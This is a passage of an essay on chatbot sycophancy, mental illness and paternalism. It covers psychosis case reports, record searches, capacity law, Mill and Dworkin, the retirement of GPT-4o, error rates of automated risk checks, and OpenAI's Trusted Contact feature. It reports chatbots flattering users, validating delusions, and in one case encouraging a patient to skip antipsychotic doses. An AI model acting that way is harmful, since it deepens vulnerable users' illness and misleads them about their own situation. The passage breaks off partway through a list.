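Other reports raise the same problem. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a girl whose chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a young man who called his chatbot Noah. The last row of the table concerns a Danish student who had uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT. He came to believe he belonged to a resistance movement that could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market.

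| Patient | Other possible causes | How the chatbot's part came to light | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 26 (Pierre and colleagues) | Lost sleep, a stimulant, depression, a tendency to magical thinking | Doctors reviewed her logs | Unspecified psychosis, possible bipolar disorder |
| Man in his thirties (Shah and Morrin) | Several drugs, severe lack of sleep, debt | He and his partner described it, and he later shared a transcript | Drug-induced mania with psychotic features |
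| Girl, 13 (Aquilina) | Probable viral illness, energy drinks, family history of mood disorder | Her parents took her phone and found thousands of messages | Bipolar disorder |
| Man, 19 (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas) | Already psychotic before his chatbot use escalated | He confided in a peer-support worker | First-episode psychosis |
| Danish man in his twenties | Illness in his family, his thesis, an injured foot | He contacted a journalist after discharge | Manic episode with psychotic symptoms |

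The Danish case is the strongest evidence that a chatbot helped cause a patient's illness, because the man had no personal or family history of mental illness and took no drugs. He and his doctors are convinced that ChatGPT contributed. But mania often first appears in early adulthood, and people under strain sometimes develop it without using a chatbot, so his doctors can't know whether he would have become ill without ChatGPT. Shah and Morrin think drugs were the more likely cause of their patient's illness, and describe the chatbot's contribution, if any, as speculative.

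### Searching the records

Case reports can't show how often this happens, so Østergaard's group searched the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients in one Danish region, dating from September 2022 to June 2025, for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Aarhus University's *New research* reports that they found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have had bad consequences for their mental illness, most commonly delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. They also found 32 who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example for company or to learn about their condition.

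*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the notes of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for AI-related words. Among the matching patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, it found 28 whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis. Of these, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, a significantly higher share than among the psychotic patients who used chatbots harmlessly. Two raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and set off new ones in a previously healthy person in only three.

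The researchers interpreted what clinicians had written, without the chat logs, and say they can't establish cause. Someone in a first episode may be more vulnerable to a chatbot, or may be more likely to turn to one to make sense of strange new experiences.

Bergson and colleagues say their prevalence of 0.013% converges with OpenAI's 0.07% for signs of mania or psychosis. The comparison is weak because OpenAI's figure covers all kinds of users in a single week, while the Vanderbilt figure covers more than three years of psychiatric patients, who should be more likely than other people to show such signs. The Vanderbilt figure is lower anyway, which suggests that the notes miss most cases, that OpenAI's system flags too many, or both. Neither search could find a patient whose clinician never asked.

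Surveys of clinicians have broader coverage but are less precise. Particle News' *Psychologists Report Widespread Patient Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health* describes an April 2026 American Psychological Association survey of 1,242 licensed psychologists, 77% of whom had patients who discussed using chatbots for purposes such as emotional support or self-diagnosis. PsyPost's *Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap* reports that, among psychologists whose patients had ongoing relationships with chatbots, 36% had seen some dependency in those patients and 15% had seen distorted thinking or delusions. In the same group, 68% had seen patients feel supported or validated, and 41% said that patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills.

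These are percentages of psychologists, so the 15% does not mean that 15% of patients became deluded. A psychologist with one deluded patient in a hundred counts the same as one with twenty. The 68% is also hard to interpret, because flattery and good support can both make a patient feel validated.

### Asking about chatbots and reading the logs

The Danish student mentioned ChatGPT when he arrived at the emergency department, but the staff did not ask further. Researchers now advise clinicians to ask routinely. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that doctors assessing new psychosis, mania or a marked change in behaviour take a "technological history", much as they already ask about alcohol and drugs. It covers:

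- which chatbots the patient uses, for how long, and whether at night
- what the conversations are about, and whether the patient will share transcripts
- whether he has named the chatbot, thinks it is sentient or is romantically attached to it
- whether it has influenced important beliefs or decisions
- how his work, relationships and self-care have fared
- how he reacts to going without it

*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) groups similar questions under use, motive, attachment, reality and risk, and effect on functioning. Hudon and colleagues offer it as a teaching aid, not a screening test, and have not yet validated it. They note that no standard approach is in wide use.

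Martin could accurately answer some of these questions, such as how many evenings he spends with the chatbot and whether he has given it a name. The question about influence is harder, because he would have to notice an effect that people in the flattery experiments tended to miss. His reaction to two weeks without the chatbot would be more informative, since his psychiatrist and Tom could observe it too.

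The logs can show what a patient has not noticed or chooses not to say. In the Danish case, the student's doctors had been considering both a manic episode and a short-lived psychotic disorder. The extent of his grandiosity became clear only when his psychiatrist read the full log, months after discharge, which helped to settle the diagnosis as mania. In interviews, clinicians had also missed how ill he was when he left. He later said that he had still been psychotic but had known what to say to get discharged.

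More often, information about the chatbot has changed the treatment rather than the diagnosis. The 19-year-old had barely improved after six weeks on an antipsychotic. He then told the peer-support worker that Noah agreed all chemicals were poisons and encouraged him to skip doses. Otherwise the drug might have seemed to have failed. His doctors switched him, with his agreement, to a long-acting injection. They told him plainly that Noah's advice had put his health at risk, without arguing about whether Noah was right. Over about three months he became less convinced of his delusions and said he was disappointed in the chatbot.

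Chat logs are limited evidence. Shah and Morrin could not rule out that their patient, who shared one conversation, had told ChatGPT elsewhere to be supportive. Patients can also mention the chatbot without disclosing what they tell it. *The Parallel Consultation* (2026) describes this gap as missing clinical evidence. Sophie Rottenberg's therapist did not know about her suicidal thoughts, and asking which apps she used might have revealed only that she used a chatbot for recipes and job applications.

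### Harm without a diagnosis

Most people harmed by a chatbot probably never see a psychiatrist. Following bad advice isn't an illness, so someone who sends a foolish message on a chatbot's advice has no reason to see one. Neither does Amanda, who spent four months believing that a reluctant man was secretly serious about her. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) lists subtler harms, including compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people. It adds that some users have intense "spiritual awakening" experiences with chatbots that can be destabilising, though psychiatry does not recognise them as mental illness.

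Psychiatrists have not agreed on a diagnosis even for the severe cases. Au Yeung and colleagues set out arguments for and against a recognised category, which they compare with gaming disorder, added to ICD-11 in 2018. A category would help doctors spot cases and give researchers common criteria, and insurers might take patients more seriously. But the label "AI psychosis" implies a cause that nobody has established, and existing diagnoses may already cover these cases, with clinicians recording the chatbot as a contributing stress. A label centred on psychosis might also draw attention away from dependence or eating disorders. People may also come to understand their own experience through a term they first met online or in a conversation with a chatbot.

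JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* reports that most respondents rejected a separate diagnosis but took the clinical concerns seriously. Only 97 people replied, all presumably interested in the subject. Their caution about a new diagnosis seems right for now, because the evidence comes mainly from patients already known to be unwell. Doctors have no comparable information about equally heavy chatbot users who come to no harm.

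If Martin did see a psychiatrist, she might reasonably find that he sleeps, eats, goes to work and has no disorder. She would have ruled out mania and psychosis but not harm from the chatbot, and Tom would still be without his lift to dialysis.

### Capacity and treatment without consent

When a patient refuses help, the law limits what clinicians may do. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions. A person lacks capacity for a particular decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do at least one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. An unwise decision does not in itself show a lack of capacity. Others may decide for a person who lacks capacity, but only in that person's best interests.

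The Mental Health Act 1983 works differently, because it can apply to someone who has capacity. Under section 2, clinicians may detain a person for up to 28 days if he has a mental disorder serious enough to warrant assessment in hospital and detention is justified for his own health or safety or to protect others. Two doctors must normally recommend it. Section 3 allows detention for treatment for up to six months, and clinicians can renew the detention. They can give detained patients most psychiatric treatment without consent, although after three months of medication an unwilling patient is entitled to a second opinion.

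A patient with poor insight into his illness can still have the capacity to weigh a drug's benefits and side effects and refuse it. Shah and Morrin describe a patient who refused the antipsychotic olanzapine in the emergency department, citing advice from ChatGPT. His doctors judged that he could not validly consent to admission and that his uninhibited behaviour might lead to accidental harm, so they detained him under section 2. During a later voluntary stay elsewhere, staff still rated his insight as poor but found that he had the capacity to refuse olanzapine, and they stopped it. His remaining symptoms cleared up over the following weeks.

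The first hospital also stopped him from using ChatGPT. Shah and Morrin acknowledge that this limited his right to receive information under the European Convention on Human Rights. They argue that the restriction was justified because he lacked capacity to decide about using the chatbot, and because it was temporary and regularly reviewed. After he left hospital, the restriction stayed in his care plan with his consent.

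These laws would not let Martin's psychiatrist control how he spends his evenings. Flattery can mislead him, but the Mental Capacity Act applies only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain prevents him from deciding, and false information is not an impairment. Giving up the quiz is at worst an unwise decision. Even if she suspected an impairment, the Act would require her to take all practicable steps to help him decide before treating him as unable to do so. For instance, she could invite Tom to come in and tell Martin why his friends keep asking him back.

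## When may others override what the user wants?

Martin's psychiatrist has no power over his evenings, but the company that runs his chatbot has a lot. It could make the chatbot less agreeable overnight, cut him off after an hour, or write to Tom about what Martin has been typing. Martin would object to most of this and say that how he spends his evenings is his own business.

### Mill's rule

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gives the classic argument that society may coerce an adult, by law or by the pressure of public opinion, only to prevent harm to other people. The person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Mill's first main reason is that even the most ordinary person knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, while outsiders must rely on general assumptions that may be false or may not fit the case. His second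 is that letting others force a person to do what is good for him causes far more harm than he would do to himself by ignoring advice.

Mill rules out force, but he would let Tom reason with Martin, plead with him, press unrequested advice on him, or avoid his company. The cancelled lifts are different because they affect Tom. Mill thinks that when people inconsiderately hurt others without violating their rights, they may justly be punished by others' opinion, but not by law. So Tom may reproach Martin for cancelling on those Saturdays whether or not the chatbot is good for Martin.

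Mill exempts children from his rule against overriding people for their own good, and few would dispute that. But he also exempts whole societies that he considers backward, which he thinks a despot may rule for their own improvement. His example shows that an exception for people who can't judge for themselves can be drawn too widely.

Mill's case against paternalism rests on consequences. In his encyclopedia entry *Paternalism*, Richard Arneson (1998) distinguishes this from the argument that people have a right to run their own lives whether or not they do it well. A trial showing that an intervention left chatbot users better off would count against Mill's argument but not against the argument from rights.

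### Soft and hard paternalism

Gerald Dworkin, the philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, proposes that one person acts paternalistically towards another by doing something if three conditions hold:

1. The action interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The other person has not consented to it.
3. The first person does it only because he believes it will be good for the other.

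If a company cuts Martin off after an hour to save money on computing, it is not treating him paternalistically, even though the conversation ends just as early as it would if the company were acting for his own good.

Dworkin illustrates the difference between soft and hard paternalism with Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. We can't warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then.

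Dworkin also separates mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. If Martin wants an honest opinion of his stories and goes to a chatbot that praises everything, he has chosen a bad means to his own end, and a weak paternalist may interfere. If he only wants praise, his friends would have to interfere by telling him that he wants the wrong thing, which only a strong paternalist would support.

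### Is a flattered choice voluntary?

Soft paternalism applies only to choices that are not voluntary, so whether it applies here depends on whether flattery makes a choice less voluntary. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg developed the most detailed account of what makes a choice voluntary, which Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. For Feinberg, a choice is less than fully voluntary if someone makes it under duress, because of a mistake about a relevant fact, in an emotional state that prevents clear thinking, through faulty reasoning, or without careful thought. Few choices pass all these tests, so he requires only that a choice be voluntary enough. A choice has to be more voluntary when the harm it risks is more serious or harder to reverse.

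Allan Brooks was mistaken about a fact, frightened and short of sleep in May 2025, so under Feinberg's account his choices were not voluntary enough to rule out interference. Someone would have been justified in interrupting him long enough to have a mathematician check the theory.

Martin's case is less clear. He left the quiz because he believes his friends pity him, which may be false, and because he believes the chatbot can judge this fairly, which is certainly false. Tom could correct the second belief by showing him that the chatbot agrees just as readily that his friends adore him. If Martin sees this and still prefers his evenings at home, his choice is voluntary enough to respect, because giving up a quiz is neither serious nor irreversible.

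Telling people about flattery often fails to protect them. A man who doesn't want to drown turns back when he learns that the bridge is damaged. In the warning-label experiment, people who learned that the chatbot might flatter them trusted it less, yet it influenced them almost as much as before. A soft paternalist might reply that they had not really taken the information in. But if Martin counts as informed only when the information changes his mind, he will count as informed only when he agrees with his friends. It would be fairer for his friends to decide beforehand what he ought to know, make sure he learns it, and then accept his decision.

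Some people also want the flattery. Arneson points out, against Feinberg, that someone's settled character can include a taste for hasty decisions and a dislike of weighing things up. A woman who has always bought her clothes from the shop assistant who praises her most is acting in character when she picks a chatbot for the same reason. So flattery alone doesn't make a choice involuntary enough for others to overrule it, but it can when it produces a false belief that matters to the choice and the choice risks serious harm.

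Predicting that the user will be grateful later does not justify overriding their choice either. In Arneson's example, young people choose to smoke because it suits their self-image, knowing that older smokers tend to regret having started. On Feinberg's view, their choice is voluntary and the state may not ban smoking for the sake of their older selves.

Arneson thinks that hard paternalism is sometimes right and that refusing it in every case is "fanaticism". A seat-belt law and a theocracy that dictates every important choice are both paternalistic, but the seat-belt law barely restricts a driver and may save his life. By the same reasoning, a reminder to take a break during a long chat could be justified even for users who know exactly what they are doing, while a nightly lockout would need a much stronger case. This seems right, but Arneson's approach requires someone to weigh the burden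 on a person against the benefit to that person, and a chatbot company has money at stake in the result.

### The removal of GPT-4o

OpenAI overrode what many of its users wanted on 7 August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the older model for most users. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers only, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice.

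*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Many users were angry that they had no say. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Another compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who snatches away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants. The 31 posts that described the change as forced or imposed were more than three times as likely as milder posts to talk about rights, though this is a small sample.

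*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers the whole dispute, with 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. About 23,000 of them contained a reason for keeping GPT-4o or objecting to changes to it, and each could be counted under one or two headings.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| The style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
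| Users' rights, including the right to choose | 29.3% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| The public interest or wider ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Help with work and daily life, or a shared history | 11.4% |

Neither study can show what most users thought. Lai studied posts from 381 accounts and Wu from 6,270, and people who were glad to see GPT-4o go had no reason to use the hashtag. Wu also used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to GPT-4o, to sort the posts, and gives only preliminary figures for its reliability.

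Others have taken the protest as evidence that OpenAI was right to remove the model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) draws on research into AI companions to suggest that the protest expressed grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. In a forum post, Adam Newgas discusses a comparison with a cigarette company that cuts off its customers for their own good, then gives in when they rage. He thinks the comparison is basically right, but adds that OpenAI botched the launch, so users also got tighter limits and weaker models.

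That second explanation matters, because people can grieve and still be right that a product has got worse. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which collected comments made just after the switch, quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning over a lost bond, and an English-speaking one who said the new version struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself. The second complaint is about the model's abilities, so it could be true or false whatever its writer felt about GPT-4o, and it is unlike the usual complaints of smokers who lose their cigarettes.

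It is doubtful that retiring GPT-4o was paternalistic, because OpenAI did not say that the model was bad for anyone. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers preferred its warmth and needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to another model. It says it was now retiring GPT-4o because newer models had better personalities and controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It also promised users more choice, on the principle of "treating adults like adults".

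There are signs of a protective motive elsewhere. According to Wu, OpenAI had described GPT-5 as an improvement on GPT-4o in avoiding "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance", and a member of its technical staff who posts as roon had called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. If protection was part of the reason, though, it was strange for OpenAI to restore the model to anyone who paid, since a subscription doesn't make a person less likely to become dependent on a chatbot.

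The safety case was also weaker in August than it later became. In October, OpenAI reported that clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from its newly updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. But in a separate automated test of such conversations, the August version of GPT-5 met the company's standards only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for the update. Both tests used unusually hard conversations, and OpenAI gave no GPT-4o figure for the automated test.

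By OpenAI's account, it stopped offering a product that few people used, which companies are generally free to do. The 0.1% figure needs careful reading, because the model was no longer the default, only subscribers could pick it, and 0.1% of every 100 million daily users is 100,000 people. The users' best complaint was that OpenAI had let them build work and friendships around a model for over a year, then removed it without notice or an equivalent. Lai suggests that companies plan for this with archives, continued access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship to a new one. OpenAI handled the second removal better, giving users notice and new controls. Even so, OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that GPT-5.1, one of the models shaped by their complaints, was gone by 11 March.

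### The case for leaving users alone

Mill's point that people know their own circumstances best would count heavily against a company that acted to protect its users. The company might learn from a woman's transcripts that she has stopped seeing her friends and talks to its chatbot every night, but not that she is nursing her dying mother and can't leave the house. She knows this, and she also knows what her nights were like before she had the chatbot.

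But she doesn't know everything that bears on her choice. She can't see how readily the chatbot agrees with other people, and participants in the month-long trials could not tell from their own experience what a different chatbot would have done for them. The company can find out both. Mill's argument is about a person's own feelings and circumstances, which she knows best, so it doesn't justify keeping these other facts from her. It is a good reason to tell her and then let her decide.

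A second worry is that outsiders present their own tastes as concern for the user. Mill complains that most people treat their own likings as the standard of right conduct, and plenty of people find it sad or ridiculous to confide in software. Preferences also easily bias judgements about influence. Dworkin cites experiments by Fox and Tannenbaum in which people generally supported a way of steering others when the example suited their politics and opposed it when it did not.

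OpenAI has taught ChatGPT to tell users who prefer talking to AI over people that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them". A lonely person who has drifted away from her friends may need to hear this, but somebody who has thought about it for years and likes solitude may feel lectured. OpenAI conceded in January 2026 that some of its models' replies were preachy. Outsiders are less likely to impose their own tastes if they have to name something the user has lost by her own standards, as Tom can with Martin's promises. But this rule doesn't protect someone whose standards the chatbot has already changed, or who has adapted them to a life with too few people in it.

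For some users the chatbot is also the best company available, and taking it away doesn't give them a friend. One user whose post Lai quotes credits GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression, and some Replika users said that app stopped them from attempting suicide. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that many people feel they can't turn to one another because they would be a burden, and that a free chatbot that is always there and doesn't judge them has an obvious appeal.

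This is a strong objection to removing a chatbot but a weaker one to making it less sycophantic. In the experiments on loneliness, a caring manner brought the relief, and a chatbot can be caring while disagreeing with a user who thinks their friends pity them. Some users will still miss the old version, like those who called GPT-4o's successors cold and robotic. Dworkin calls an intervention "impure" paternalism when it restricts more people than it protects. A change that protects one user in 1,400 from a breakdown is probably worth making if it only makes the chatbot slightly less pleasant for the others, but it may not be if some of them lose the one thing that helps them cope at night.

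People can also move their chatbot use to places where nobody sees it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported on this three days before GPT-4o was retired, and OpenAI still offered a version of the model to software developers. Someone who rebuilds a companion at home may lose whatever safeguards ChatGPT had. Nobody has counted how many people did this, and most won't go to the trouble over a change in tone. They have far more reason to hide their use if they expect the chatbot to report them.

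The last objection is about power. To decide which users have become unhealthily attached, a company has to define healthy attachment and read and classify users' conversations. It could then present a cost cut as a safety measure, or discourage habits that harm only its business. In September 2025 OpenAI began moving some sensitive or emotional conversations to other models mid-chat, regardless of which model the user had picked. This may well have been right for someone in danger, but users could not check how OpenAI decided which conversations were sensitive, and they had little power to refuse the switch.

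The usual reply is that a company that tunes a chatbot for approval is already steering its users. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, summarising the New York Times investigation, describes OpenAI as having in effect turned a dial that made a neutral tool into an emotional friend. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised the idea of nudging people towards better choices, argue more generally that any way of presenting options will make some choices more likely than others. A chatbot has to have some tendency to agree or disagree, and whoever trains it sets that tendency, on purpose or not. A company that makes its chatbot less sycophantic gives up one kind of influence over its users. It can do this without judging what is good for them, since it only has to stop the chatbot from saying things because users like to hear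 them.

This reply is convincing about sycophancy, but people often stretch it too far. A company that has trained its chatbot to flatter users may undo that training, but this doesn't give it the right to intrude on them in other ways. Users' own ratings also pushed the chatbot towards flattery, so a company could say that it gave people what they chose. Users did choose the flattering answers, but they hadn't agreed to get flattery in place of the honest opinion that many of them thought they were reading.

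### Four ways to intervene

Much of the disagreement about protecting users comes from treating very different actions as one.

| Action | What the user loses | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the default for everyone | The behaviour he was used to | Openness about the change, and evidence that it serves users by their own standards |
| Warn him | A moment's attention, and perhaps some dignity | The warning is true and bears on his choice |
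| Restrict him | Something he has chosen | Strong grounds to think that his choice isn't voluntary enough and risks serious harm, or that he is endangering others |
| Tell someone else | His privacy, permanently | His agreement, or an immediate danger and a recipient who can help |

A change of default barely counts as paternalism if the user can easily undo it, and it mainly needs to be made openly. Dworkin distinguishes between knowing that something has changed, knowing why, and knowing how the change is meant to work on you. OpenAI could tell users all three when it makes ChatGPT less agreeable. This would probably do little to weaken the default's effect, since a study of end-of-life care found that a default worked just as well when people were told it had been chosen because defaults are usually effective. A company need not let users reverse every change. It might let them adjust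 the model's warmth but, for the sake of the company's own honesty, not let them make it agree with falsehoods. Moving a user to another model after he has picked one overrides his choice rather than changing a default, so it needs the stronger justification in the third row.

Warnings are easy to justify but often weak. Mill would let anyone press a warning on Martin. It is unclear whether Sophie Rottenberg ever contacted the crisis line that ChatGPT gave her, and her mother says Sophie was unable to act on much of its advice. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a person trained to assess the risk. A warning leaves the user to make that connection, which a suicidal person may be unable to do.

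### How often would a check be right?

A company that wants to warn, restrict or report particular users has to find them first. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that its initial estimates may change materially.

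Suppose that 0.07% is the true rate of psychosis or mania, and that a company has an automatic check which catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Both accuracy figures are invented. Out of 100,000 users, the results would be:

| | In a psychotic or manic state | Not in one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 63 | 999 | 1,062 |
| Not flagged | 7 | 98,931 | 98,938 |
| Total | 70 | 99,930 | 100,000 |

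Only 63 of the 1,062 flagged users, about 6%, are ill. Across ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, the check would find 504,000 ill people, miss 56,000, and wrongly flag nearly 8 million.

The check does badly because illness is rare, which is also why bad sleep is a weak sign of a delusional spiral. For half of the flagged users to be ill while the check still catches 90% of cases, it could wrongly flag only about one healthy user in 1,600. A second check with the same accuracy, applied only to the flagged users, would raise the share who are ill from 6% to 85% if the two checks' mistakes were unrelated. Their mistakes would probably be related, since a novelist writing dialogue for a deluded character could easily fool both.

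OpenAI's real system may be much better than this. Its 0.07% figure is an estimate that depends on detection. If it is simply the share of users the system flagged, the system can't be wrongly flagging 1% of all users. But the figure does not show how often the flags are right. A system that flags 70 people in 100,000 might have found 63 ill people and made 7 mistakes, or found 18 and made 52. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases. Human reviewers would help only up to a point. Clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time when they judged whether ChatGPT's replies in such conversations were desirable, and that may be easier than judging a stranger's state of mind from a transcript.

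How much these errors matter depends on what the company does next. If the chatbot asks each flagged person how they have been sleeping, the sixteen who are well lose a few seconds, and some may be annoyed. If it stops agreeing that the neighbours are spying on them, all seventeen probably benefit. Locking all seventeen out would seriously wrong the sixteen who are well, several of whom may be relying on the chatbot to get through a bad week.

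### Restricting a user and telling someone else

A restriction could still be right in a case like Brooks's, where his long hours on ChatGPT, his fear of being followed and his letters to the authorities together gave far more cause for concern than a single flag. As with the man at the bridge, the purpose would be to find out whether he knew what he was doing, so the restriction should last only as long as that takes. A company might pause the conversation about encryption, tell him plainly that the chatbot can't verify his discovery, and have a trained person reply when he objects. It should still let him use the chatbot for other things, such as recipes. The company has no such grounds for restricting Martin. At most, it could show him how the chatbot treats the opposite opinion.

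Telling someone else is harder to justify because it can't be undone. Rottenberg's case is the strongest argument for it, because she had told ChatGPT things that her parents and therapist did not know, and they all wanted to help her. Even Feinberg's view allows others to interfere with a choice that would lead to death if the person is not in an emotional state to think clearly. But Rottenberg may have confided in ChatGPT partly because it would not tell anyone, and if users learned that it might, some would stop confiding in it and tell nobody. A chatbot company also has only a transcript and a flag, while doctors who override a patient's wishes have usually examined the patient and must follow the law on capacity or detention.

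The company also has to choose whom to tell. The woman whose husband reads her messages and keeps her bank card might well be flagged, because she is awake at night, frightened, and suddenly sure that someone is controlling her. The company's records could list her husband as her contact, even though she would have named her sister if anyone had asked her beforehand.

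## Can users agree in advance to let others step in?

A company that asked its users beforehand whom to tell would be less likely to alert the wrong person. Asking first would also answer part of the objection to paternalism, since on Dworkin's definition an act that the person has agreed to is not paternalistic. Suppose that two years ago Martin told Tom, "If I ever stop coming to the quiz, come round and drag me out." If Tom came round now, he would be doing what Martin asked. But Martin may now tell him to go home, and Tom would have to decide whether to follow the earlier request or the present one.

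### Tied to the mast

In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He stops his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders not to free him even if he begs. Ethicists call this kind of agreement a Ulysses contract, after his Latin name. According to *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, supporters of these contracts recommend them mainly for bipolar disorder and addiction, where patients can often predict what they will want at their worst.

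In a psychiatric advance directive, a patient writes down while well how she wants doctors to treat her if she becomes too ill to decide. A self-binding directive goes further, because in it she agrees in advance to be admitted and treated against her will. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that she cannot revoke it in the circumstances for which she wrote it.

*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* sets out the Netherlands' explicit rules for these directives. The patient must be at least 16, and an independent doctor must confirm that she has the capacity to decide. She must describe the circumstances that call for treatment, the treatment itself, its maximum length and the conditions for ending it. This answers Mill's worry that outsiders don't know a person's circumstances, since the patient specifies them herself. Directives work less well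 in an emergency, because legal authorisation can take more than four weeks, and someone in a manic episode can do a lot of damage in that time.

In a UK survey of 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 77% thought self-binding, or agreeing in advance to let others step in, was a good idea (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021, *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*). The question began "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea", which may have encouraged agreement, and only about one in eighteen people on the charity mailing list used for the survey completed it. Among supporters who gave reasons, 89% mentioned that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. One wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon."

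Far fewer people make such plans than want them. *Why have I not been told about this?* reports that 88% of people in the same survey wanted to plan their care in advance, but 64% had not done so.

### Do such agreements work?

*Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial with 394 people in France who had schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder. Hospitals had admitted all of them against their will in the previous year. Half could write a directive with help from a peer worker, someone with experience of mental illness whose job is to support other patients. The other half received information about directives and could write one on their own.

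| Over twelve months | Offered a peer worker | Given information only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a directive | 54.6% | 7.1% |
| Admitted against their will at least once | 27.0% | 39.9% |
| Admitted at all | 35.7% | 39.9% |

The last row's difference was not statistically significant, so the main change seems to be that more patients went into hospital willingly. The directives probably don't account for all of this change, because staff followed one during a crisis in only 22 cases in the first group, while about 25 fewer patients in that group had a forced admission than the second group's rate would predict. Talking through a possible relapse with someone who had been ill may also have helped. Patients and doctors knew who was in which group, which may have affected the results too.

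Other trials have had conflicting results. Tinland and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis of five trials in which advance statements cut the risk of compulsory admission by 25%, but *Advance decision-making in mental health* mentions two larger trials that found no overall reduction in compulsory treatment. The French figures on how many patients complete a directive are clearer. About one in fourteen patients who received only information wrote one.

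Gamblers can bind themselves with much less paperwork. Someone who registers with Gamstop, Britain's self-exclusion scheme for online gambling, asks operators to refuse them for between six months and five years. Gamstop (2026) had 614,738 people on its register in July, more than half of them on the five-year term. By the end of 2025, more than half of those choosing five years had also opted for automatic renewal, according to Focus Gaming News' *Sharp rise in gambling self-exclusions among younger people in the UK*. Many people evidently want a binding commitment, but *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* describes a Swedish survey in which only about 9% of people who had gambled in the past year had ever excluded themselves.

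Many gamblers who ban themselves from gambling break the commitment. The review *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes one study in which people had fewer symptoms of problem gambling six months after excluding themselves, and another in which about a third returned to a venue they were banned from. *Self-exclusion from gambling* cites a survey of people under lifetime bans, of whom only 13% had not gambled at all since signing up, an average of six years earlier. That is a strict standard, and people who gamble less often than before have still benefited. Swedish users interviewed for *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder* described respite from the stress of gambling, but wanted the ban to cover unlicensed foreign sites, where many people relapse. Someone who agreed to similar limits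 on ChatGPT could likewise open another chatbot.

### How Trusted Contact works

On 7 May 2026 OpenAI began offering adults an arrangement of this kind. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and its help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe these steps:

1. The user opens the settings and enters the name and email address of one adult, with a phone number if he likes.
2. OpenAI invites that person and explains the role. If they do not accept within a week, the feature stays off, and the user can choose someone else.
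3. An automated system looks for conversations about self-harm that suggest a serious safety concern.
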